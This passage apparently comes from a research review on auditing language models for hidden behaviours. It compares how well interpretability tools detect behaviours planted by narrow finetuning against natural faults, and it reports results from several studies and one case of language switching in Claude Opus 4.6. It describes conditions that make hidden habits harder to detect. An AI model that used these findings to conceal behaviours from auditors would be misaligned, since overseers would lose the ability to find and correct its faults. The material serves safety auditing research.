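All these results could mislead if planted behaviours differ from those that arise unintentionally. Planting a behaviour usually involves brief training on one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 models trained this way with those of the models they came from, and found that the differences revealed the subject of the training. The paper concludes that these signals are artificially strong compared with what ordinary, more varied training would leave.

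The marks can help outside methods too. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after further training. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the words that stood out were about baking. Another model had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its list included "kitten" and "furry".

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection by planting each of three harmless habits in different ways. The habits included a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines. Within each family, they adjusted the training so that the models showed the habit about equally often. Any large difference in how easily a tool found the habit would then come from how it was planted.

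With activation oracles, an investigator identified the habit 41.1 per cent of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3 per cent of the time in "students", which learned the habit by imitating the answers of such a model. Models whose makers had worked the habit into the original training, which is probably closer to how real faults arise, were also often among those in which the habit was hardest to find. Diluting the training with unrelated material, which earlier researchers had recommended for realism, did not reliably make a habit harder to find. In eight comparisons, it lowered the oracles' success twice, raised it twice and made little difference in the other four.

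These models have only about a billion weights each, so larger ones may behave differently. The inside tools contributed something, since an investigator who saw only ordinary answers to unrelated questions found almost nothing in most of the models. But the best results generally required comparison with the original model, and Szablewski and colleagues point out that many real systems have no natural counterpart for this comparison.

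Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find, because it can damage the model. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models from Pando by a gentler method. The more this restored a model's general abilities, the more of its hidden rule the logit lens tended to recover. Among their own medical models, those that had kept more of their abilities revealed more about the racial bias but less about a gender bias. A planted behaviour is therefore not necessarily easier to find than a natural one, and a method's score on one set of models may not carry over to another.

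The most direct evidence on behaviours that nobody planted comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). An AI system searched ordinary transcripts for unexpected behaviour, such as a strange coding error, and then changed the prompt to see what made the behaviour more or less frequent. Another agent had to predict whether a given change would matter. It could read the transcript, and in some trials it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions here for either of the two models studied.

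This result weakens the case for relying on success in the games, but it does not show that the tools are useless on natural faults. Most of the behaviours were simple, and the transcript often showed the cause. The agent also had to predict the effect of a change rather than discover a habit that nobody had noticed. Karvonen and colleagues think that more sophisticated behaviour might leave clearer traces inside the model, though they don't find the result encouraging.

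An inside tool has helped to explain at least one fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the natural language autoencoder suggested the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. One such question mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". Following the autoencoder's clue, they searched the training data and found questions that had been translated into English but were paired with answers still in the original language.
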